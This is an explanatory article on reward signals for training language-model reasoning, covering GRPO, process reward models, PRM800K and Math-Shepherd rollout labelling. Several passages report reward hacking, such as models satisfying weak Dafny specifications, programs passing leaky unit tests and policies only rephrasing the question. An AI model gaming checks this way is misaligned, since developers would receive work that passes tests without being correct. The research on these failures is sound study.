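# Generating reward signals for language-model reasoning without human preference labels

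## Rewards for reasoning and what human labels provide

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over what could come next. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities. The model attempts a problem many times, a person or a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. When the problem needs reasoning, as in mathematics or programming, the attempt usually contains a written chain of steps before the answer. Much of the difficulty with such problems is finding a reward that is practical to compute millions of times and still accurate enough to be worth optimising.

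In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older technique, the scores are based on human judgments. In the usual method, which Lambert (2026) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains against that second model's scores. Many reasoning problems have an answer that a program can check, which allows other ways of scoring. Researchers have since developed methods that score single steps and methods that need no known answer.

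### One problem and its vocabulary

A baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls, sells 20 rolls and packs the rest into bags that hold 4 each. How many bags does she need? Here is one attempt:

1. 3 × 12 = 36 rolls.
2. 36 − 20 = 16 rolls left.
3. 16 ÷ 4 = 4, so she needs 4 bags.

The language model is called the *policy* because it chooses each next step. It defines a probability distribution over all possible solutions. The three lines, including the final answer, form one *trajectory*, and each line is a *step*. The boundaries between steps are a convention. In the OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained their model to put each step on its own line so that a program could separate them. The problem together with the first line or two is a *prefix*. If the policy starts from the prefix that ends at "36 rolls" and continues to an answer, that continuation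 is a *rollout*. Sampling is random, so ten rollouts from one prefix can end in several different answers.

An *outcome reward* is one score for the whole trajectory, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A *process reward* scores every step. Suppose a model computes 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 20 = 14, then 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5, and rounds up to 4 bags. The outcome reward is 1 because 4 is the right answer, but a process reward would mark the second step as an error because 36 − 20 is 16.

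A *reward model* learns to predict such scores, which is useful whenever the true answer is unavailable. An outcome reward model estimates whether a solution is correct overall. A process reward model (PRM) gives a score after each step, so ranking whole solutions requires a rule for combining those scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them. If a PRM gives the three steps of the flawed attempt 0.98, 0.10 and 0.90, the solution scores about 0.09, so one bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

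### From a score to a changed model

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If the policy always solves the problem, one more correct attempt is no reason to change anything. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, and the difference is the *advantage*. An earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates the baseline with an extra network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the extra network, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares them with one another. For attempt *i* in a group of *G*, let *r<sub>i</sub>* be its reward, *r̄* the mean of the group's rewards and *σ<sub>r</sub>* their standard deviation. The advantage is

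$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Suppose the policy attempts the baker's problem four times and answers 4, 3, 9 and 16. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong attempt gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the first attempt more likely and those in the other three less likely, in proportion to their advantages. Two other terms in the GRPO objective limit how far the policy can move in one update and how far it can drift from a reference model.

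With an outcome reward, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, which is crude. The attempt that answered 16 got its first two lines right and only forgot to divide, yet training lowers the probability of the correct lines as well as the wrong one. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for process rewards, which normalises the step scores across the whole group and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from that point onwards.

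If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the group produces no update. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove more generally that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update is a contrast between the correct and incorrect attempts, multiplied by the group's standard deviation, which is √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G* when *k* of *G* attempts are correct. That multiplier is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. Unanimous groups are common. A policy that solves the baker's problem one time in four will produce a unanimous group of four about 32% of the time. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight.

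Practitioners disagree about dividing by the standard deviation, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves this step out. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, calls the effect of the division a difficulty bias because a group split seven to one has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it inflates the advantages on problems the policy finds very easy or very hard. This is right about the odd one out, whose advantage is 2.65 in size, but the other seven attempts get only 0.38 each. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the lopsided group still has a smaller multiplier than an evenly split one, 0.33 against 0.50. Without the division the multipliers would be 0.11 and 0.25, so dividing narrows the relative gap between the two groups without reversing it.

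The other main use of a reward is *best-of-N*, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes N solutions, a reward model scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used this procedure on GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school problems, with a reward model they called a verifier. They found that it improved accuracy significantly. If a developer then fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring solutions, the procedure becomes rejection sampling.

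Best-of-N is also a convenient way to compare reward models, since they can all choose from the same solutions. In the conference version of their study, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) let each method choose from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. A PRM trained on human step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems, against 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. They deliberately did not train the policy against the PRM, so the result does not show how well the PRM would score a policy that changes in response to its scores, which is harder than choosing from a fixed set.

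### Preferences, step labels and answer keys

People can supply at least three quite different things to this machinery, and the phrase "human feedback" tends to blur them.

A *preference* is a choice between two answers. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two chatbots. No answer key could settle which poem is better, so the label can only record which one a reader likes more. The reward model then learns to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. Preferences are relative, which is awkward for reasoning. If "9 bags" and "16 bags" are both wrong, an annotator who has to choose between them may well pick the one with the tidier explanation, and the reward model will still learn from that choice.

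A *correctness label* on a step records whether that step is right, such as whether the subtraction in line two is correct, regardless of other attempts. It also locates the error, which neither a preference nor an outcome reward does. However, the annotator has to follow the mathematics and read the attempt line by line.

An *answer key* is a list of known correct final answers. Once someone has established that the baker needs 4 bags, a program can check any number of attempts by any policy. Test cases do the same job for code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose training used only rewards of this kind and a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

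An answer key works for every attempt at a problem, so people pay for it only once, but they have to pay for new preferences and step labels with each attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in every step. That comes to about 5.3 million attempts, far too many for annotators to read.

The kind of label does not determine the form of training. A developer can use an answer key to pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, then train a reward model on the pair as if a person had preferred the correct one. Lambert points out that the result is still a preference-style model.

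### The making of PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels, with their study, and later papers on automatic labelling often compare their methods against it. The problems come from MATH, a collection of competition-style mathematics questions with checkable answers. A single model, fine-tuned from GPT-4, generated all the solutions. Annotators produced 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. After the researchers removed quality-control items and steps that annotators could not complete, about 800,000 labels remained, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

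Annotators marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step met the same criteria and also made progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative. The written instructions allowed about 30 seconds to verify a step, and told annotators to mark it as bad if checking it took pencil and paper, because the explanation was inadequate. A true statement that led to an obvious dead end was also bad. The labels therefore mix correctness with clarity and usefulness, so an automatic method that tests only for correctness will sometimes disagree with them for reasons other than error.

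One solution in the released data shows what annotation involved. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first step restates the goal, and the annotator rated it neutral. The third step wrongly factorises 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, and the annotator rated it negative. The annotator spent more than four and a half minutes on the solution, including rating some alternative third steps.

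Label collection ran in two phases. In the first, which yielded about 5% of the labels, annotators rated several alternative continuations at each step and could write their own when all of them were bad. Many alternatives were repetitive, and annotators spent a lot of time supervising long, uninteresting solutions. In the second phase, the model wrote complete solutions in advance, and annotators labelled steps only up to the first negative one. They saw the correct final answer, which could help them resolve their own misunderstandings, but not a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one route. To qualify, annotators had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions, and they were given further unannounced test questions as they worked.

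In the second phase, the researchers looked for *convincing wrong-answer* solutions, because an attempt with an obvious blunder teaches a reward model very little. These were solutions that their current best PRM scored highly but whose final answer did not match the key. Unless the automatic grader made an error, the PRM had misjudged at least one step in each. The researchers repeated the search over ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. Only 13.2% of the solutions in this phase end correctly, against 85.1% in the first phase, although 74.1% of the individual steps are correct.

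Lightman and colleagues estimate that this kind of selection makes labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as picking solutions at random. The estimate comes from a smaller simulation in which their large PRM supplied the labels instead of human annotators, so it does not measure human hours saved. Repeatedly retraining the selecting model in the simulation was unstable and brought no improvement, so the value of the ten rounds of retraining remains unclear.

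The researchers used a simulation because human labels were too expensive for them to compare selection strategies at full scale, or to run a controlled comparison of process and outcome rewards with real annotators. They also took solutions from only one model, to get the most out of a limited supply of labels. That supply was small by the standards of later training: DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated as many attempts in about 200 training steps as the PRM800K annotators labelled in the whole project. Lightman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "there is no simple way to automate process supervision", although they were already using their own large PRM to label data for smaller models. Before the end of that year, a method called Math-Shepherd had replaced annotators with sampled continuations.

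### What automation still takes from people

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice between human and automatic step labels as a tradeoff between fidelity and scale. Automatic methods also differ in how much human work they depend on. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that self-play, in which models generate their own training material, shifts the human work of curation to whatever the feedback is based on, such as an answer key, a code interpreter or a majority vote. The table below shows what human work each main family of automatic reward depends on. "Nothing beyond the problems" refers only to the scoring stage, since all of these models first learned from text that people wrote.

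| Method | Where the score comes from | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Checking final answers | A program compares the answer with the key, or runs code on tests | Answer key or test cases |
| Sampling continuations | The results of rollouts from each prefix, checked against the key | Answer key |
| Tree search | The same check, with rollouts spread over a tree of partial solutions | Answer key |
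| Judge model | Another language model's assessment of the reasoning | Rubric or instructions, and often human labels in the judge's own training |
| Agreement among attempts | How often the policy's sampled answers coincide | Nothing beyond the problems |
| Model probabilities | The probabilities a model assigns to answers or steps | Nothing beyond the problems in some versions, an answer key in others |

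## Choosing what the reward should measure

The methods in the table produce scores that measure different things. Sampling continuations estimates how likely a policy is to finish correctly from a given point, whereas a judge model usually assesses whether a step is right. Papers call both process rewards, and it is easy to compare them as if they measured the same thing.

### Four quantities

Let *x* be the problem, *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s<sub>T</sub>* the steps of a trajectory, *a* its final answer and *a*\* the answer in the key. A bold **1** with a statement in brackets equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. *Outcome correctness* belongs to the whole trajectory:

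$$R = \mathbf{1}[a = a^*]$$

*Step correctness* asks whether a step is valid given everything before it:

$$c_t = \mathbf{1}[s_t \text{ is valid given } x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}]$$

How a step should be judged depends on the steps before it. If a policy has already miscounted the rolls as 14, "14 ÷ 4 = 3.5" follows correctly from a false line. Some developers avoid this issue by discarding every step after the first error.

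*Value* is the probability that a given policy π finishes correctly from the current prefix:

$$V^\pi_t = P(\text{a rollout by } \pi \text{ from } x, s_1, \dots, s_t \text{ ends in } a^*)$$

Developers usually estimate it by sampling rollouts. It depends on the policy as well as the prefix, since a strong policy may recover where a weak one fails. *Progress* is the change in value that a step brings:

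$$A^\pi_t = V^\pi_t - V^\pi_{t-1}$$

Here *V*<sub>0</sub> is the chance of success before the first step. After the last step the solution is complete, so the value equals *R*. The progress scores of a solution therefore add up to *R* − *V*<sub>0</sub>.

Suppose a policy solves the baker's problem half the time. In one three-step attempt, its chance of success starts at 0.50, rises to 0.75 after the first step, then falls to 0.25 after the second and 0.00 after the third.

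| Step | Outcome | Step correctness | Value after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 × 12 = 36 rolls. | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 2. 20 ÷ 4 = 5. | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 3. So she needs 5 bags. | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.25 |

The arithmetic in the second step is correct, but the step leads to a dead end because it counts bags for rolls the baker has already sold. It does more damage than any other step, yet its correctness label is 1. A correctness reward would encourage the policy to write it again, while a progress reward would discourage it. The outcome reward penalises all three lines equally.

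The two measures can also disagree in the other direction, when a wrong step barely lowers the value. Take an attempt that begins with the same first line and continues "36 − 20 = 14". The subtraction is wrong, so its correctness is 0. Its value might fall only slightly, to 0.70, because the policy can still reach 4 bags by correcting the error or by dividing 14 by 4 and rounding up. Suppose it corrects the error, writes that 16 rolls are left (value 0.95) and answers 4 (value 1.00). The correctness labels are then 1, 0, 1, 1, while the progress scores are +0.25, −0.05, +0.25 and +0.05.

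### Measuring progress under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that step rewards should measure progress. They start with a weakness of ranking by value in beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each by several candidate steps and discards all but the best. In their example, one candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another, from a different prefix, raises it by 0.20. Ranking by value keeps the harmful step, because its prefix was more promising to begin with, and drops the prefix from which the policy was making progress.

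The obvious choice is to measure progress under the policy in training, but in reinforcement learning this adds nothing. The standard update already weights each step by its value under that policy, and subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prefix leaves the expected update unchanged. A progress bonus with weight α therefore just multiplies the update by 1 + α. Setlur and colleagues instead measure progress under a separate policy μ, which they call the *prover*, and give each step the effective reward

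$$V^\pi_t + \alpha\,(V^\mu_t - V^\mu_{t-1})$$

A very weak prover fails from almost every prefix, so its progress scores are close to zero. A very strong prover's scores are also close to zero, because it can solve the problem even after a pointless step, such as restating the question. Its scores therefore barely distinguish good steps from bad ones.

With a best-of-*K* prover, the reward for a step depends on *K*. The prover samples *K* attempts from the policy and picks the best with a perfect checker, so if the policy succeeds with probability *p*, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Suppose a step raises *p* from 0.10 to 0.20. With *K* = 4, the prover's success probability rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the step's reward is 0.25, more than twice the 0.10 gain under the original policy. With *K* = 32, the probability rises only from 0.97 to just under 1.00,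 and the reward is 0.03.

The theoretical result in *Rewarding Progress* is similar. The guaranteed improvement grows with how much the prover's scores vary across the steps the policy might take, and shrinks if the prover's assessment conflicts too strongly with the policy's own. A prover can be useful even if it is weaker than the policy. In search experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for the 27-billion-parameter model than the larger model was for itself. Search with the combined reward was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. Setlur and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning with the combined reward was over 7% more accurate and about six times as sample-efficient as with outcome rewards alone, though only for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models.

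### Checking the outcome by program

Value and progress both inherit the errors of whatever program decides that a final answer is right. Such a program can accept a wrong answer (a false positive, at rate ρ<sup>+</sup>) or reject a right one (a false negative, at rate ρ<sup>−</sup>). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, write the average reward that the program gives as

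$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid R] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,R$$

A checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones gives wrong answers an average reward of 0.05 and right ones 0.90. This shrinks the gap that drives training from 1 to 0.85. Training can tolerate a lot of this noise when it is random. In one study in the survey, a 7-billion-parameter model that started at 4.82% on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, reached 75.85% after training with clean rewards and 72.02% after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. Consistent errors can be much worse, because the model can learn to produce whatever answers the checker wrongly accepts.

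**Answer matching.** An answer matcher extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard format and compares it with the key. Acceptance shows only that the two answers are equivalent under the matcher's rules. Most of its errors come from rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and tested them on four common matcher configurations, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. For the default configuration of the math-verify library, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures, and even a full stop after the answer could cause a rejection. Difficult mathematics was rarely the cause of failures. Another of the four configurations accepted 10,001 when the key was 10,000, because it ignored relative differences of up to 0.01%.

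Real policies do not produce those rewrites in the same proportions, so Xin's figures are not error rates for training. Studies of actual model outputs still find many correct answers being rejected. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. In another, a rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used in its place accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) combines the two by using a model to check only the answers that the rules reject. This recovers some correct answers, but the model can also accept wrong answers that the rules had rejected.

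**Unit tests.** Tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so passing doesn't guarantee that the program works on other inputs. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task, and a wrong program that passes them will pass every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of these tasks, with rewards based on the original tests in one set of runs and on roughly a hundred generated tests per task in the other. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions finished only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks. Zhang also audited the rewarded programs that failed the larger suite and found that only about half were really wrong, so stronger tests evidently make mistakes too.

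Weak tests did more harm in *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which trained a coding agent on long software-engineering tasks. On the same 4,889 tasks, the agent scored 59.1 after 200 training steps with strengthened tests, but never exceeded 55.5 in 350 steps with the original tests. In large codebases, a patch may more easily pass the tests without fixing the bug, but the two experiments also differ in many other ways.

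Tests taken from real software projects also reject correct work, often because they check details of the original fix that the task description never mentions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a training set that uses such tests. When a model suspected that a test was too narrow, coding agents wrote a patch that followed the description but differed from the original fix in the suspect detail, then ran the tests on it. The audit found that 1,091 tasks (48%) reject a correct patch, and models from two different developers agreed on 963 of them. Tests seem to accept wrong fixes less often than this in at least one comparable collection. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) judged 324 of 5,016 rewarded attempts at SWE-smith tasks (6.5%) to be wrong fixes.

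Stricter tests can reduce false positives but increase false negatives. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra tests cut the false-positive rate on one problem from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct solutions that passed fell from 100% to 80.52%. By Gupta and Joshi's formula, the gap between the pass rates of correct and incorrect solutions narrows slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78. The stricter tests may still be worthwhile, since one experiment in their survey found that false positives did more harm than false negatives when the gap was the same.

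**Proof checkers.** Lean is a formal language for mathematics whose kernel, a small core program, verifies every inference in a proof. Acceptance is as close to certainty as any automatic reward gets, but it applies only to the formal statement, which a person or a language model first has to translate from the original problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. If the translation omits the condition that the set is non-empty, Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed. But the statement is false, because the empty set is compact and contains no point where a maximum could occur, so no honest attempt can earn a reward. In the paper's pilot study, 19% of machine translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

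Other mistranslations make a problem trivial. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a problem whose assumptions contradicted one another, so any conclusion followed from them. Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The paper's automatic checks of five benchmarks raised 4,833 warnings, with some duplication because they covered several versions of the same benchmark. For 398 of these warnings, the paper had a machine-checkable demonstration that the statement was unprovable or vacuous.

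Models can learn to exploit such gaps during training. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its formal specification. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models satisfied weak specifications without solving the intended task.

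In principle, Lean could also check step correctness line by line, but this is hard because translating a written step into Lean can change its meaning. Experts found that *LeanSide* (2026), a system for checking students' written proofs, had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student's small error prevented the Lean version from compiling, and the system's automatic repair loop corrected the error, which a step label is supposed to record.

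**Wrong reasoning can produce right answers.** Even a perfect answer matcher would accept the attempt that counts 14 rolls, divides by 4 and rounds up. Formal proofs are different because the checker verifies the whole argument. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted a model's attempts by whether the answer was right and whether the reasoning was valid. The scores from two PRMs, one trained on PRM800K's human labels, matched the correctness of the final answer more closely than the validity of the reasoning.

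### Combining step scores

The right way to combine step scores into one score for a solution depends on what they measure. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that step *t* is correct given that the earlier steps are, the rules of probability give

$$P(\text{every step is correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the scores of its steps. Taking the minimum instead judges a solution by its weakest step and avoids penalising it for having many steps. Some training methods also use the minimum to assign credit.

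Multiplying value scores across steps counts the same risk several times, because each score already accounts for everything up to the final answer. Suppose a value model scores the steps of one solution 0.30, 0.50 and 0.95, and those of another 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60. The first solution starts badly and then finds the key idea, while the second starts well and then goes wrong. The product ranks the second solution higher, by 0.49 to 0.14, and so does the minimum, by 0.60 to 0.30. The last score ranks the first higher, by 0.95 to 0.60, and is the only one of the three measures based on the complete solution alone.

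Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this by choosing among eight solutions per problem. The last score worked better than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on rollout-based labels, but worse for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge model. Progress scores can be added, and their sum is the last value minus *V*<sub>0</sub>. All solutions to a problem share the same *V*<sub>0</sub>, so ranking them by total progress is the same as ranking them by the last value.

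### Matching the quantity to the use

**Error-finding** calls for a reward that measures step correctness. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on the same 860,000 solutions with two sets of labels and tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on error-free solutions. Rollout-based labels, which measure value, gave 40.1, and a judge model's correctness labels gave 46.5. Human labels gave 56.5 with less than a third as much data, though on different solutions. The ranking reversed when the PRMs picked the best of eight solutions, with 65.9% for rollouts, 65.3% for the judge and 64.9% for human labels. These differences are small, and taking the most common answer beat all three with 66.2%, so best-of-N results are a poor guide to whether a PRM can find errors.

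**Search** has to choose which unfinished solution to extend, based on where each is likely to lead. Value measures this directly, but correctness still helps. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) found that a correctness model was better at detecting early errors and a value model was better at detecting later ones. They trained one model to predict both and ranked partial solutions by a weighted sum of the two predictions. In beam search on MATH-500, this was 3.8 points more accurate than correctness alone and 5.0 points more accurate than an outcome reward model. Setlur and colleagues add progress to value for a similar purpose, and report that this made beam search about eight times as compute-efficient as value alone.

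Training usually starts from outcome correctness, which measures the result that the developer wants. Adding a progress reward helps most on hard problems. When every attempt in a group fails, the outcome reward produces no update, but a progress reward can still favour the steps that brought the prover closer to a solution. Rewarding each step by its value is riskier, because a step that does nothing keeps the value of its prefix. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's values in this way, the policies they trained only rephrased the question.

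Whether training should reward correct steps depends on how the solution will be used. Setlur and colleagues argue that a policy may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. A correctness reward would penalise the miscount in the repaired attempt even though the policy later fixed it. That penalty discourages useful exploration if only the answer matters, but it is justified if someone will rely on every line of the working.

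## Labelling steps by sampling continuations

An answer key can be used to label individual steps by sampling rollouts from each step and counting how many reach the right answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used these counts to train a PRM without human step labels. Much of the later work on automatic step labels either copies this procedure or tries to fix it.

### The Math-Shepherd procedure

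1. A sampling policy writes several solutions to each problem. Wang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for this, drew 15 solutions per problem from each and removed duplicates.
2. A program splits each solution into steps.
3. From the prefix that ends with each step, a rollout policy samples *K* continuations. Math-Shepherd used *K* = 8, with Llemma-7B, an open model for mathematics, as the rollout policy.
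4. The program compares the final answer of each rollout with the answer key.
5. The step receives a label. A *soft label* is the share of rollouts that ended correctly. A *hard label* is 1 if at least one rollout ended correctly and 0 if none did.
6. A PRM learns to predict the labels.

If *a<sub>j</sub>* is the final answer of rollout *j*, the soft label and the hard label of step *t* are

$$\hat V_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*] \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_t = \mathbf{1}[\hat V_t > 0]$$

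The soft label estimates the value *V<sub>t</sub>* under the rollout policy. In the paper's example, a polynomial *p* of degree four has leading coefficient 1 and roots at 1, 2 and 3, and the problem is to find *p*(0) + *p*(4), which is 24. One sampled solution has a correct first step, *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)(*x* − *r*), but ends with the answer 20, so its outcome reward is 0. Of three rollouts from that first step, two end with 24 and one with 20, so the step's soft label is 2/3 and its hard label is 1.

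The PRM minimises the cross-entropy loss −[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)], where *y* is the label and *r* is the predicted score. This loss works for both kinds of label. Wang and colleagues chose hard labels for their main experiments, mostly for convenience, because a language model can then classify a step by predicting one of two special tokens, without any change to its architecture. Their dataset has about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

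To check the labels, Wang and colleagues annotated 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter rollout policy and *K* = 4, the hard labels agreed with 86% of the annotations. An earlier approach, which compared steps with reference solutions, reached about 75%. The 86% figure is weak evidence of how accurate the training set's labels are, because that set used a much smaller rollout policy, twice as many rollouts and mostly harder problems. With a sample of 160, the margin of error is about five points either way. The labels were clearly worse when the rollout policy had not seen the 160 questions in training.

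From 256 attempts per problem by LLaMA2-70B, the PRM picked a correct solution for 93.2% of GSM8K problems and 44.5% of MATH-500 problems. An outcome reward model did so for 91.8% and 40.4%, and choosing the most common answer was right for 88.0% and 39.4%. On a Hungarian national exam from outside the training data, selection by a PRM scored 63 points out of 100, compared with 54 for an outcome model and 46 without selection. On MATH, the PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4, whose writing differs from that of the open models whose solutions the PRMs ranked.

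For reinforcement learning, Math-Shepherd gave the policy the process reward model's score at the end of each step. Mistral-7B improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step scores account for 2.3 of the 6.2 points gained on GSM8K and 1.7 of the 4.4 on MATH. Because the outcome rewards came from a trained model, the result does not show that step scores beat checking answers directly against the answer key.

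### False positives and false negatives

Hard labelling marks a step as correct if at least one rollout from it succeeds, which can produce two kinds of error. A *false negative* is a correct step from which every rollout fails, usually because the rest of the problem is too hard for the rollout policy. A *false positive* is a wrong step from which some rollout still reaches the right answer, either by correcting the mistake or by making another that cancels it.

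If each rollout from a step succeeds with probability *V*, all *K* fail with probability (1 − *V*)<sup>*K*</sup>. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time from a correct step and *K* = 8, that probability is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%. The table gives the chance of a wrong hard label for three kinds of step.

| Step | *K* = 4 | *K* = 8 | *K* = 16 | *K* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10% of rollouts succeed | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
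| Correct, 20% of rollouts succeed | 41% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| Wrong, 5% of rollouts succeed anyway | 19% | 34% | 56% | 96% |

More rollouts make false negatives rarer and false positives more common. With enough rollouts, every step from which success is possible at all gets the label 1. This would explain why the hard labels in *Math-Shepherd* became less accurate as *K* rose above 4.

A PRM trained on such labels inherits both errors. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained one that gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. It gave only 40.3 to a step that correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23.

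*SCAN* (Ding, Shi et al., 2025) measured how often the errors occur. It ran eight rollouts from each step of the solutions in ProcessBench, where human annotators have marked the first error, and took the first step with no successful rollouts as the predicted first error. The prediction was wrong for 51.8% of solutions when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was the rollout policy and for 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These rates count whole solutions, so they are not directly comparable with the figure of 14% of steps. If each label were independently right 86% of the time, all the labels in a five-step solution would be right only 47% of the time.

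Verdicts that came too early were concentrated on questions the rollout policy rarely solves. With the Qwen model, verdicts that came too late were concentrated on questions it usually solves, where it can recover from a mistake for a step or two before it fails. Most of the late verdicts were close to the true error.

Dropping questions that are too easy or too hard for the policy is a precaution that takes little compute. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, sampled 32 answers to each question before building their dataset, OmegaPRM, and discarded any question with no correct answers or no wrong ones. This filter removes only the easiest and hardest questions. A question that the policy solves 10% of the time passes it 97% of the time, and hard labels are often wrong for steps in the policy's solutions to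 such a question.

### Precision and cost

Soft labels avoid the all-or-nothing verdict, but eight rollouts give only a rough estimate. The standard error of a soft label is

$$\text{SE}(\hat V_t) = \sqrt{\frac{V_t(1 - V_t)}{K}}$$

At *V* = 0.5 and *K* = 8, the standard error of the estimate is 0.18. Progress is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.25 when both values are near 0.5. That is as large as the progress made by the first step in the baker's example. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

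Those rollouts use the most compute. Labelling 100,000 ten-step solutions with eight rollouts per step takes 8 million rollouts, or 7.2 million if the program skips the last step, where the answer is known. Rollouts from early steps are also long. If each rollout has as many steps as remained in the original solution, the rollout policy generates 360 steps to label one ten-step solution. Stopping at the first step from which no rollout succeeds saves some work, and finding that step by binary search saves more.

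### Soft labels or hard labels

Researchers disagree about whether soft or hard labels produce better PRMs. Luo and colleagues trained PRMs on each and tested how often they classified a step correctly. Accuracy was 70.1% with soft labels and 63.3% with hard labels. A third version, trained on pairs of alternative next steps, reached 64.2%. If the two steps in a pair have success rates *p* and *q*, this version is trained to prefer the first with probability (1 + *p* − *q*)/2.

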